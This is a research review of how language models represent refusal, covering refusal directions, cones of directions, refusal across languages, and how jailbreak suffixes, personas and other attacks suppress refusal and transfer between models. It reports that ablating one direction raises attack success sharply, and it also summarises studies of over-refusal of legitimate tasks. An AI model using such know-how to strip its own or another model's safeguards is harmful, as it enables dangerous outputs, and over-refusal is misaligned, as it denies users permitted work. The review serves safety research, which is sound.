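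Fitting such a map also requires knowing which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might make it possible to find a map without any matched examples. Koepke and colleagues cite Jha and colleagues (2025), who translate embeddings without matched examples by using cycle consistency, which requires that a vector translated into the other space and back return to where it started. Success without matched examples is stronger evidence of a common shape than a map fitted to matched pairs. But Koepke and colleagues caution that such results, often cited as evidence of convergence, come from restricted settings and do not extend to real-world collections of pictures and text.

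### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates each of a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Ideally, each vector, or feature, represents something recognisable, such as legal language or the name of a city. If two models had matching dictionaries, researchers could identify which features they shared, not just show that their activations were arranged similarly overall.

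The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features first. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes pairing the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features. The share tended to be higher for smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

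If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between two different models might be the most the method can detect. Failing to find a counterpart for a feature, such as one for refusal, would also be weak evidence that the second model lacks that feature.

The results across models are encouraging but limited. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Wolfram and Schein, used sparse autoencoders to compare two small models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and found that layers at similar depths tended to be more alike. Bello and colleagues found that a linear map could reconstruct one Gemma model's dictionary of features from another's more accurately than it could with random matrices. But their derivation assumes that both dictionaries list corresponding features in the same order, and training autoencoders separately does not ensure this. *SharedSAE*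 (2026) proposes learning a single dictionary for several language models, which would remove the need to match features afterwards.

### What a similarity score can show about refusal

Two models may have a high similarity score and still represent refusal completely differently, because the score is an average over many inputs. Suppose researchers compare two models on 10,000 prompts, only 100 of which are close to the line between refusing and answering. If the models share 60% of their neighbours on the other 9,900 prompts and none on those 100, the average is still 59.4%.

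The score also combines thousands of coordinates, and refusal may depend on only a few of them. Suppose two prompts differ by 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, so the distance between them is 64. If they also differ by 10 in one more coordinate, which controls refusal, the distance rises to only 64.8. That would hardly change which prompts are neighbours, but a later layer that read only the refusal coordinate could treat the two prompts very differently.

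Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma 2 9B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The two versions matched closely at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction-following. Lee and colleagues found that the token vectors of Llama 3 models were arranged in nearly the same way before and after this kind of training, with correlations close to 1. This training can therefore change how a model responds to requests while leaving its token vectors and its handling of ordinary text almost unchanged.

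Two models with a low similarity score could still share a refusal mechanism. They might organise most topics differently, yet each have a direction that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers, with a simple map between the two directions.

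## Whether refusal is a single feature within one model

Looking for a map between two models' refusal directions is only worthwhile if each model has one such direction, or at least a few related ones. Research since 2024 is mixed on whether they do. One direction is often enough to switch refusal on or off, but other directions can do this too, and refusals given for different reasons only partly share a direction.

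### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. A chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's message stops and the answer begins. The researchers averaged the activations at each of these tokens in every layer, once over 128 harmful requests and once over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages at each token and layer is a candidate direction. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

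To choose among the candidates, they used a quick measure of refusal on a smaller set of requests. If p is the probability that the answer begins with a token typical of the model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", the measure is

log(p / (1 − p))

A score of zero means that the response is as likely as not to begin this way. The selected direction was the one whose ablation gave harmful requests the lowest average score, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average score of harmless requests above zero, and ablating it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last few might work only by blocking words like "I".

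In Llama 3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12. Ablating it gave harmful requests an average score of −9.7, equivalent to a refusal probability of about 0.006%, and adding it gave harmless requests a score of 7.7, or more than 99.9%. Adding the direction had a weaker effect in Llama 3 70B, where the score was only 0.13, or about 53%, and barely met the condition.

Both effects held on 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones, and the models often gave unsafe answers after ablation. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. On another set of 159 harmful requests, permanently removing the direction raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78.0% in Qwen 72B. Scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

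Llama 2 was a partial exception. After the removal, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version succeeded 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that include safety guidelines. The model may therefore have another way to refuse when its instructions call for it. If so, the effect is not general, because giving Qwen 7B the same guidelines lowered its attack success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

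Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They searched each model for the direction that best controlled refusal, so they showed that such a direction exists but not that it is the only one.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Instead of subtracting averages, they trained a vector to have the effects that a refusal direction should have when ablated or added. They then trained sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂, … so that every mixture of them would have those effects too:

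r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … , where no λ is negative

All such mixtures together form a cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal vector would weaken refusal.

The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

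Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, so they set a stricter test. They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions that came close to this standard suppressed refusal far better than random vectors, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the ordinary refusal direction.

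Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but the same results could come from several signals that feed one decision. Suppose a later layer adds an activation's two coordinates, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 7. A harmful request at (5, 5) has a total of 10. Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 5) and ablating (0, 1) leaves (5, 0), so either ablation lowers the total to 5 and prevents the refusal. A harmless request at (1, 1) has a total of 2, and moving it 6 units along either direction raises the total to 8, which causes a refusal. Every direction between the two works at least as well. This model has a two-dimensional cone and two independent refusal directions, and ablating both lowers the total further than ablating one, yet it has a single rule for refusing.

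The search method may also have made the directions look more alike than they are. The researchers produced the example answers for training by ablating or adding the ordinary refusal direction, so they were looking for other ways to produce the same outputs. They acknowledge that using the same target answers throughout may have hidden some mechanisms.

### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as incomplete questions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories include hate speech, help with crime, requests that treat the model as human, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

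In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two categories of refused request typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. These scores are not evidence of a shared component, because a score of 0.5 is possible even when two kinds of refused request are no more alike than either is to a harmless one. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, so their directions start from roughly the same point. If the averages for two categories were as far from each other as each was from the harmless average, the three points would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

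Steering gives better evidence of something shared. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that each unaltered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. After steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of both, whichever category's direction they added. They compare steering to a single control knob. The choice of direction did change the style of refusal. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led to reminders that it is not, while safety directions led to refusals that mentioned harm or illegality.

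The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because models that refuse nearly everything leave little room for differences. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in two of the models. It left Qwen's refusal rates near their starting point, at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones, and raised Llama's only to 65% and 70%.

The directions looked much less interchangeable under ablation. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that the models stopped refusing.

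| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures for general safety are surprising, because the general safety direction resembled Arditi and colleagues' direction more than any other category's did. The figures also fit poorly with the paper's statement elsewhere that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals "collapse". The choice of layer and token cannot explain the difference in Llama 3 8B, because both studies used the same ones.

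The mixture is still one direction, and it worked well in all three models, probably because averaging over many categories cancels what is specific to each and keeps what they share. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features recurred across categories, while many others were specific to certain topics or styles. But they recorded activations just before the answer begins, so the shared features may represent the coming refusal more than the reasons for it.

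*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the shared starting point by giving each kind of refusal its own harmless control. It uses 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asks for something it should not provide, such as a real person's private number. The other two are the controls, which have nearly the same wording as the prompts they match. In six models, the directions for ignorance and safety had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

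They also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. This is the same finding in another form, because two directions with a cosine similarity of c each have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along that line, which is 0.71 even when the directions are perpendicular.

Probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of refusal. Those trained to tell safety refusals from their controls classified ignorance refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on ignorance refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The ignorance probes may instead have had a useful direction but the wrong cut-off for safety refusals. Accuracy depends on both, whereas AUROC would have measured only how well the probes ranked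 safety refusals above their controls.

In the last few layers, the two kinds of refusal separated along a direction specific to ignorance. The researchers infer that a model first computes whether to refuse and then why. But the gap between the probes was already present in early layers, so the order may be less clear. Information about the reason is probably there from the start, and the late layers may mainly turn it into words.

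### Mistaken refusals and refusals on instruction

Over-refusal is when a model declines a legitimate task, such as translating a sentence about a crime, because the text looks dangerous. Maskey, Dras and Naseem studied it mainly in Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026). Ablating one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, which broadly agrees with Arditi and colleagues. In a further comparison, ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%.

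Maskey and colleagues argue that over-refusal has a different geometry from the refusal of harmful requests, and that this geometry varies with the task. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the main refusal direction. Both directions start from the average of answered harmless prompts, so the similarity would be 0.5 if the averages for answered harmless, over-refused and refused harmful prompts were equally far apart. Over-refused prompts also lay close to answered prompts for the same task, rather than near refused harmful requests. A steering method tailored to each task eliminated over-refusals and left 30% of harmful requests refused.

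The evidence is suggestive but limited. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. The proportional difference under ablation is also modest, as over-refusals fell by 55% and refusals of harmful requests by 69%.

A model can also refuse simply because its instructions tell it to. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares such refusals with ordinary safety refusals in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce and suppress the behaviour, beyond which adding more directions has little effect.

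Safety refusal needed only one dimension. The researchers tried three ways of finding directions. All three worked in Qwen, and all but principal component analysis worked in Llama. Principal component analysis subtracts the data's average, then finds the directions along which the data vary most. The data here were differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and their average is the usual refusal direction, so this method may have subtracted the direction it was meant to find.

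For instructed refusals, ablating even five directions was not enough. It had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. Ablating the safety directions also had little effect, except that it suppressed refusals of harmful requests when the instructions said to refuse only those. Instructed refusal therefore seems to work partly through another mechanism, which might also be why the system prompt protected Llama 2.

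However, the researchers tested the two kinds of refusal somewhat differently. For safety refusals, they compared prompts before the model had answered. For instructed refusals, they compared texts that already included a written refusal or answer. The second comparison may capture what a finished refusal looks like rather than what makes a model write one.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

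A refusal direction may mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records how harmful a request is and another records whether the model is about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model refuses are at (8, 6), and harmless requests that it answers are at (0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives a refusal direction of (8, 6), which combines both properties. Separating them also requires harmful requests that the model answers, at (8, 0), and harmless ones that it refuses, at (0, 6), but the usual batches contain very few of either.

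*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's internal representation of the request as harmful or harmless. The researchers also found requests that a model refused even though it internally represented them as harmless.

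This is hard to test because models often use the same words to refuse a request and to judge it harmful. One experiment, the "reply inversion task", can separate the two by asking the model whether a request is harmful and having it answer "No" or "Certainly". A vector that only promotes refusal should push the answer towards "No", while one that makes the request seem harmful should push it towards "Certainly".

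It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether steering made it represent a request as harmful or only made it refuse. Under steering, Gemma refused to discuss yoga and described it as dangerous, but it may have represented yoga as harmless and produced a stock justification for a refusal that steering had already caused. Arditi and colleagues left this open, noting that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

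Zhao and colleagues found further evidence by training models to accept harmful instructions. The training changed what the models would answer but barely changed their internal judgement of harm, so a model can apparently keep its representation of harm after it stops refusing.

This matters for attack transfer because models could learn the same concept of harm from ordinary text, such as news reports and crime novels, without sharing a way of refusing. If researchers map one model's "refusal direction" onto another's and find a good match, they may have matched only the concept of harm.

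### One model in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a model has a different refusal direction for each language by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, bringing compliance to around 90% or more in nearly every language in three models from different families.

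The shared direction did not make the models equally safe in every language. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the direction is much the same across languages but that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in languages other than English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama it was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But it was 0.32 for Yoruba, despite Llama's very high compliance in that language, so this measure of separation cannot fully explain the differences in compliance.

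Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen 2.5 14B. Compliance with harmful requests began at 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Since ablation cannot raise a rate of 92% very far, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room it used up:

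Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A rise from 90% to 95% gives Δ = 0.5, the same as a rise from 20% to 60%.

Belarusian behaved much like English. Ablating the English direction raised Belarusian compliance from 24% to 99%, and ablating the Belarusian direction raised English compliance to 93%. Ablating the Bashkir and Tajik directions mostly failed to raise compliance, even in their own languages. Tajik compliance did not change (Δ = 0), and Bashkir compliance fell (Δ = −1.30). Ablating the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, almost where it started.

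Adding the English direction still reduced compliance considerably, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova emphasises that this effect is much weaker than in Belarusian, where compliance fell to 1%. But it also means that the model has a way to refuse Bashkir and Tajik requests, which the requests themselves seldom trigger. Harmful and harmless prompts were hardly separated in these languages, with silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07, so subtracting one average from the other would mostly yield noise.

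Some of the apparent compliance may be misunderstanding, because the judge counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance. A model that handles Bashkir poorly might give a useless answer to a request it would have refused in English. These results also come from a single model.

### What two models could share

The simplest possibility is that each model has a single refusal direction and the two models share it. The evidence for a single effective direction is strongest for ordinary safety refusals. Researchers would need to compute this direction from varied prompts, because ablating one computed from a narrow category may not suppress refusal well.

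If refusal instead occupies a cone or a larger subspace, two models could share it even if the directions chosen to represent it differ. Suppose that, after their representation spaces are aligned, both models have the same cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A selection procedure might choose (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. The two directions would have a cosine similarity of zero, yet each would control refusal in both models. A fair comparison would map many directions from the source model's cone and check how many control refusal in the target model.

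The models could also share a link from recognised harm to refusal. Comparing directions cannot establish this, because the link concerns how a model uses its representations. Two models might have matching harm directions and matching refusal directions but need very different amounts of harm to trigger a refusal. To test for a shared link, researchers could steer each model by increasing amounts along its harm direction and measure how far the activations then move along its refusal direction in later layers. They could also vary the link while keeping the base model the same by using *HARC* (2026), a training method intended to tie the two directions together more closely.

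## Whether successful attacks act on the refusal direction

Attack transfer is evidence about shared refusal features only if the attacks work by changing those features. Even if two models had matching refusal directions, the same attack might defeat both for an unrelated reason. Optimised suffixes are the easiest attacks to check because researchers can compare a model's activations on the same request with and without the suffix.

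Ball and colleagues did this with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, they made 100 suffixes per request, or 10,000 per model. For Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, they used one suffix per request. They then tried suffixes on requests they hadn't been made for, and used a larger Llama model to judge the answers.

A suffix could fail on the request it was made for and still succeed on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

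### Three measures of what a suffix does

Let v be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Let a be the activation at the end of the request alone, and a′ the activation once the suffix is there. The researchers measured three things:

- refusal connectivity, s = a · v, which is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction by itself;
- suffix push, Δ = a · v − a′ · v, which is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction;
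- orthogonal shift, δ = ‖(a′ − (a′ · v)v) − (a − (a · v)v)‖, which is how far the suffix moves the activation sideways, at right angles to v.

In the earlier example, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the harmful request is at (10, 5), which gives it a refusal connectivity of 10. If a suffix moves the activation to (9, −3), its extent along the refusal direction falls from 10 to 9 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 3, so the push is 7. The perpendicular component grows from 5 to 9, so the sideways shift is 4.

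In all four models, the most successful suffixes greatly reduced the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction, while the least successful barely changed it. To weigh the three measures against each other, Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a suffix will succeed on a request:

log(odds) = c + β₁s + β₂Δ + β₃δ + terms for the products of each two measures

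They rescaled each measure to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of 1 means that raising the measure by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The last column of the table gives the constant c as a probability, which is roughly the chance of success for a pair with average values on every measure.

| Suffixes made for → tried on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Sideways shift | Pseudo R² | Chance for an average pair |
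|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | −1.43 | 2.46 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 7.9% |
| Vicuna → Vicuna | −1.37 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | −0.22 (ns) | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 → Llama 3.2 | −0.30 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen | −1.43 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.5% |
| Qwen → Llama 3.2 | −0.12 (ns) | −0.12 (ns) | 0.63 (ns) | 0.16 | 0.04% |

(ns = not statistically significant)

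Within each model, suffixes that pushed activations further from refusal succeeded more often. This push was the strongest of the three predictors in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity had a somewhat larger effect. Requests that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak, except in Llama 2, where the effect was not significant.

In Vicuna, push predicted almost nothing on its own (−0.05), but its coefficient rose to 1.12 when the regression included the other measures. A likely reason is that a request that starts far along the refusal direction gives a suffix more room to push it back, but also needs more pushing. These two effects cancel out unless the regression accounts for the starting point.

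The regression could also test a simple threshold account of refusal. If s′ is the extent that remains after the suffix, then Δ = s − s′, and before rescaling the first two terms are

β₁s + β₂Δ = (β₁ + β₂)s − β₂s′

If a model refuses whenever s′ is above some threshold, the starting extent s should make no difference once s′ is known. That requires β₁ = −β₂. Vicuna's coefficients of −1.37 and 1.12 look close to this and Qwen's do not, but the researchers divided each measure by its own standard deviation, so we can't tell from the published coefficients whether the condition holds. Including s′ directly in the regression would show whether s still makes a difference.

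The regressions for the small models may overstate statistical significance because they treat 800,000 pairs of requests and suffixes as independent. Refusal connectivity depends only on the request, so it has at most 100 distinct values. The evidence for push is better because push varies with both the request and the suffix.

### How much the measures explain

The pseudo R² values look low, but they do not give the share of variance explained, as an ordinary R² does. The commonest version compares the likelihood L that the fitted model gives to the observed results with the likelihood L₀ under a single probability for every pair:

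pseudo R² = 1 − log L / log L₀

When an attack's success depends partly on chance, even the correct probabilities would score well below 1. Still, values between 0.07 and 0.28 are low enough that other factors could have a large influence. The researchers measured activations at one layer and one position, so later computation in the model could also determine whether an attack succeeds.

A high pseudo R² can also be misleading. The regression for Qwen's suffixes on Llama 3.2 has a pseudo R² of 0.16, more than twice Vicuna's, but none of its measures is significant. A regression with seven adjustable parameters can fit a good deal of noise when the data include very few successes.

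### Why transfer is easier in one direction

When suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, all three measures predicted success, much as they did for Qwen's own suffixes. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, an average pair had about a one in 2,700 chance of success, which would give about three successes if all 8,000 pairs were average. The true number may be higher, because some pairs are much more favourable than average, but it was evidently too small to estimate the measures' effects. The null result therefore does not show that Qwen's suffixes work on Llama 3.2 by some other mechanism.

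Why did Llama's suffixes do better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama? A suffix that defeats a strict model may have to be stronger, or the lax model may be easy to defeat with anything. The constants in the four regressions on these two models allow a rough estimate of each effect. Suppose that the log odds for an average pair are a sum of three parts:

weakness of the target + strength of the source's suffixes + a bonus if source and target are the same model

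The constants are −2.46 for Qwen on itself, −4.53 for Llama 3.2 on itself, −5.26 for Llama to Qwen and −7.89 for Qwen to Llama. If the bonus is the same for both models, nearly all of the asymmetry in transfer would come from Qwen being the easier target. That difference would be worth 2.35, a factor of about 10 in the odds, while the greater strength of Llama's suffixes would be worth only 0.28, a factor of about 1.3.

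The bonus is 3.08, a factor of about 22, so these suffixes exploit much that is specific to the model they were made for. The calculation is rough, because the constants describe average pairs rather than overall success rates, and it covers only two models. But it suggests that a shared push along refusal directions and a more lenient cut-off in Qwen could explain the direction of the asymmetry, even if the strict model's suffixes are not much better.

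The regression also does not show whether a suffix that transfers works the same way in both models. Each pair has one value for each measure, so the analysis does not compare the push a suffix causes in the source model with the push it causes in the target. A suffix could defeat the source mainly by moving its activations perpendicular to the refusal direction, and defeat the target mainly by pushing its activations away from refusal.

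### What the sideways shift suggests

Larger shifts at right angles to v went with more success in every model, although these sideways shifts should make no difference if refusal depends only on the extent along v. In Llama 2, their effect was almost as large as that of push. In Qwen, the coefficient for the sideways shift fell from 0.97 when the researchers used it alone to 0.17 when they added the other measures, so most of its apparent effect came from suffixes that moved activations a long way in every respect.

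This is evidence against the measured refusal direction, v, being the whole mechanism. It is weaker evidence against there being a single refusal direction, because v may be slightly off. If the true direction were 30 degrees away from v, a suffix that moved an activation 10 units back along the true direction would appear to push it 8.7 units back along v and shift it 5 units sideways. The sideways shift would then predict success only because v was a poor estimate.

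The suffixes might also suppress other refusal directions, such as those in the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that attacks can affect several directions unequally. In a version of Llama 3 8B trained to have multiple refusal directions, prompt attacks reduced the activations' similarity with five of them by 10% to 58%. That training was meant to stop attacks from suppressing every direction at once, so ordinary models may behave differently.

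Sideways movement may also have nothing to do with refusal as such. It might, for example, help the model stay on the topic of the request, or disrupt its processing in a way that makes any trained behaviour less reliable. δ measures how far the activation moved but not in which direction, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

### A vector from one type of attack can stop another

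In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of attack, including personas, poems, fictional settings and optimised suffixes, in seven chat models. For each type that worked well on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the model's average activation on requests with the attack minus its average activation on the same requests without it.

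They then took successful attacks of each type, subtracted a jailbreak vector from a middle layer at every token, and counted how many still succeeded. Vectors from one type of attack stopped most attacks of other types, even when the two types had little in common on the surface. Subtracting the vector for optimised suffixes, which read as gibberish, stopped every tested attack on both Vicuna models and on Qwen 1.5 14B.

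A vector of the same length in a random direction also stopped some attacks, often because it made the answer incoherent or irrelevant. Jailbreak vectors worked far better, and the model usually refused outright. They were also better than random vectors at causing jailbreaks when the researchers added them to harmful requests.

The shared effect could be to make a request seem less harmful. To test this, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful questions with harmless rewordings, and removed it from each jailbreak vector. The table gives the share of successful attacks that still worked after each kind of subtraction.

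| Model | Jailbreak vectors | The same, without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

Removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors took away much of their ability to stop attacks in six of the seven models, but had little effect in MPT 7B. In all seven, what remained of the vectors still stopped attacks better than a random vector did. The researchers concluded that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism of the attacks but not the only one. They also cautioned that a single contrast may not capture everything a model represents about harm, so some of that information may remain in the vectors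 after the removal.

The results for the three Llama models are less certain because most attacks failed on them, leaving two or three types of attack and 37 to 50 examples per model. The paper also gives Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B the same average and standard deviation in the middle column, so one entry may be a copying error.

The similarity between jailbreak vectors is, on its own, poor evidence that attacks share a mechanism. Within each of the four weaker models, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of between 0.49 and 0.66. But they all start from plain harmful requests, and, as with the refusal categories of Joad and colleagues, a common starting point alone can produce a similarity of 0.5. Removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors removed much of their effect on behaviour but made them only slightly less similar, so most of the similarity comes from something other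 than what lets them stop attacks. Every attack adds a wrapper to a plain request, so the vectors may be similar partly because they all represent the presence of a wrapper.

The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not match how well an attack worked. Poems and distracting tasks caused the largest drops but were not the most successful attacks. One persona attack succeeded on about 96% of requests to Qwen 1.5 14B but caused a fairly small drop. A model might represent such a request as harmful and still answer it if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps.

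A smaller result in a vision-language model also suggests that different attacks have something in common. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that directions computed from two other collections of attacks protected LLaVA-1.5 about as well as the original direction, with attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points. However, it compared datasets and categories of harm, not very different methods of attack.

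### Probes that fail on new types of attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a dataset of 10,800 attempts, and recorded how five models responded. They then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the prompt's last activation, averaged over the layers. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns.

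When the test prompts used the same methods as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy was above 80% in two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% in Gemma and Qwen. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested each probe on the method left out. Average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better on new methods only in the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training.

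Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt rather than a universal one. This would fit Angell and colleagues' finding that persona attacks transfer far more often than ciphers. When Kirch and colleagues used the probes to steer the models, the neural-network probes changed compliance more reliably than the linear ones, so the features that the probes detect seem to affect behaviour.

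However, a probe can predict success on familiar attacks without detecting how any of them work. Suppose that method A succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and method B on 10 of 100. A probe that only identifies the method, and predicts success for every A and failure for every B, will be right 180 times out of 200. But identifying A and B provides no basis for predicting whether method C will succeed. Poor accuracy on new methods may therefore be due to the probe having learned to identify methods, rather than to a difference in how the attacks work.

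As with the probes of Son and colleagues, low accuracy may also come from a misplaced cut-off rather than poor ranking. Reporting the AUROC for each new method would show which. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies may both be right, because they address different questions. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery asked whether reversing an average shift would stop attacks that had already worked. Kirch and colleagues asked what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones.

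Suppose personas and ciphers both lower a harmful request's component along the refusal direction from 10 to 4, and the model refuses above 5. Every persona and cipher then gets past refusal, but a persona produces a harmful answer only if the model stays in character, and a cipher only if the model can decode it. Adding 6 back along the refusal direction would stop both attacks. But a probe trained to predict which personas succeed would learn to detect whether the model stays in character, which wouldn't help predict which ciphers succeed, even though both attacks need the same shift.

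The choice of models may also matter. Most of the evidence for shared jailbreak vectors comes from older models that are easy to jailbreak. Of the five models Kirch and colleagues tested, the probes generalised best in the Mistral model, which was the easiest to jailbreak. Different attacks may have more in common when a model has little safety training to overcome. Running both analyses on the same attempts in the same models would help show whether this is the reason.

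A shared shift is the more relevant finding for attack transfer, but both studies compared attacks within one model at a time. Even if every attack on a model suppresses its representation of harmfulness, that model's harmfulness direction may differ from those of other models. An attack could also transfer through a feature that no other type of attack uses.

### Putting back what an attack removed

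A drop along the refusal direction may result from an attack's success rather than cause it. A model's coming refusal is easiest to detect at the end of the prompt, so an attack that works for any reason might leave a low value there. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery partly addressed this by repeating their measurements with a harmfulness direction averaged over the whole request. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

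A direct test is to restore the lost component while leaving the attack in place. If s is the extent for the plain request and s′ the extent under attack, the restored activation is

a″ = a′ + (s − s′)v

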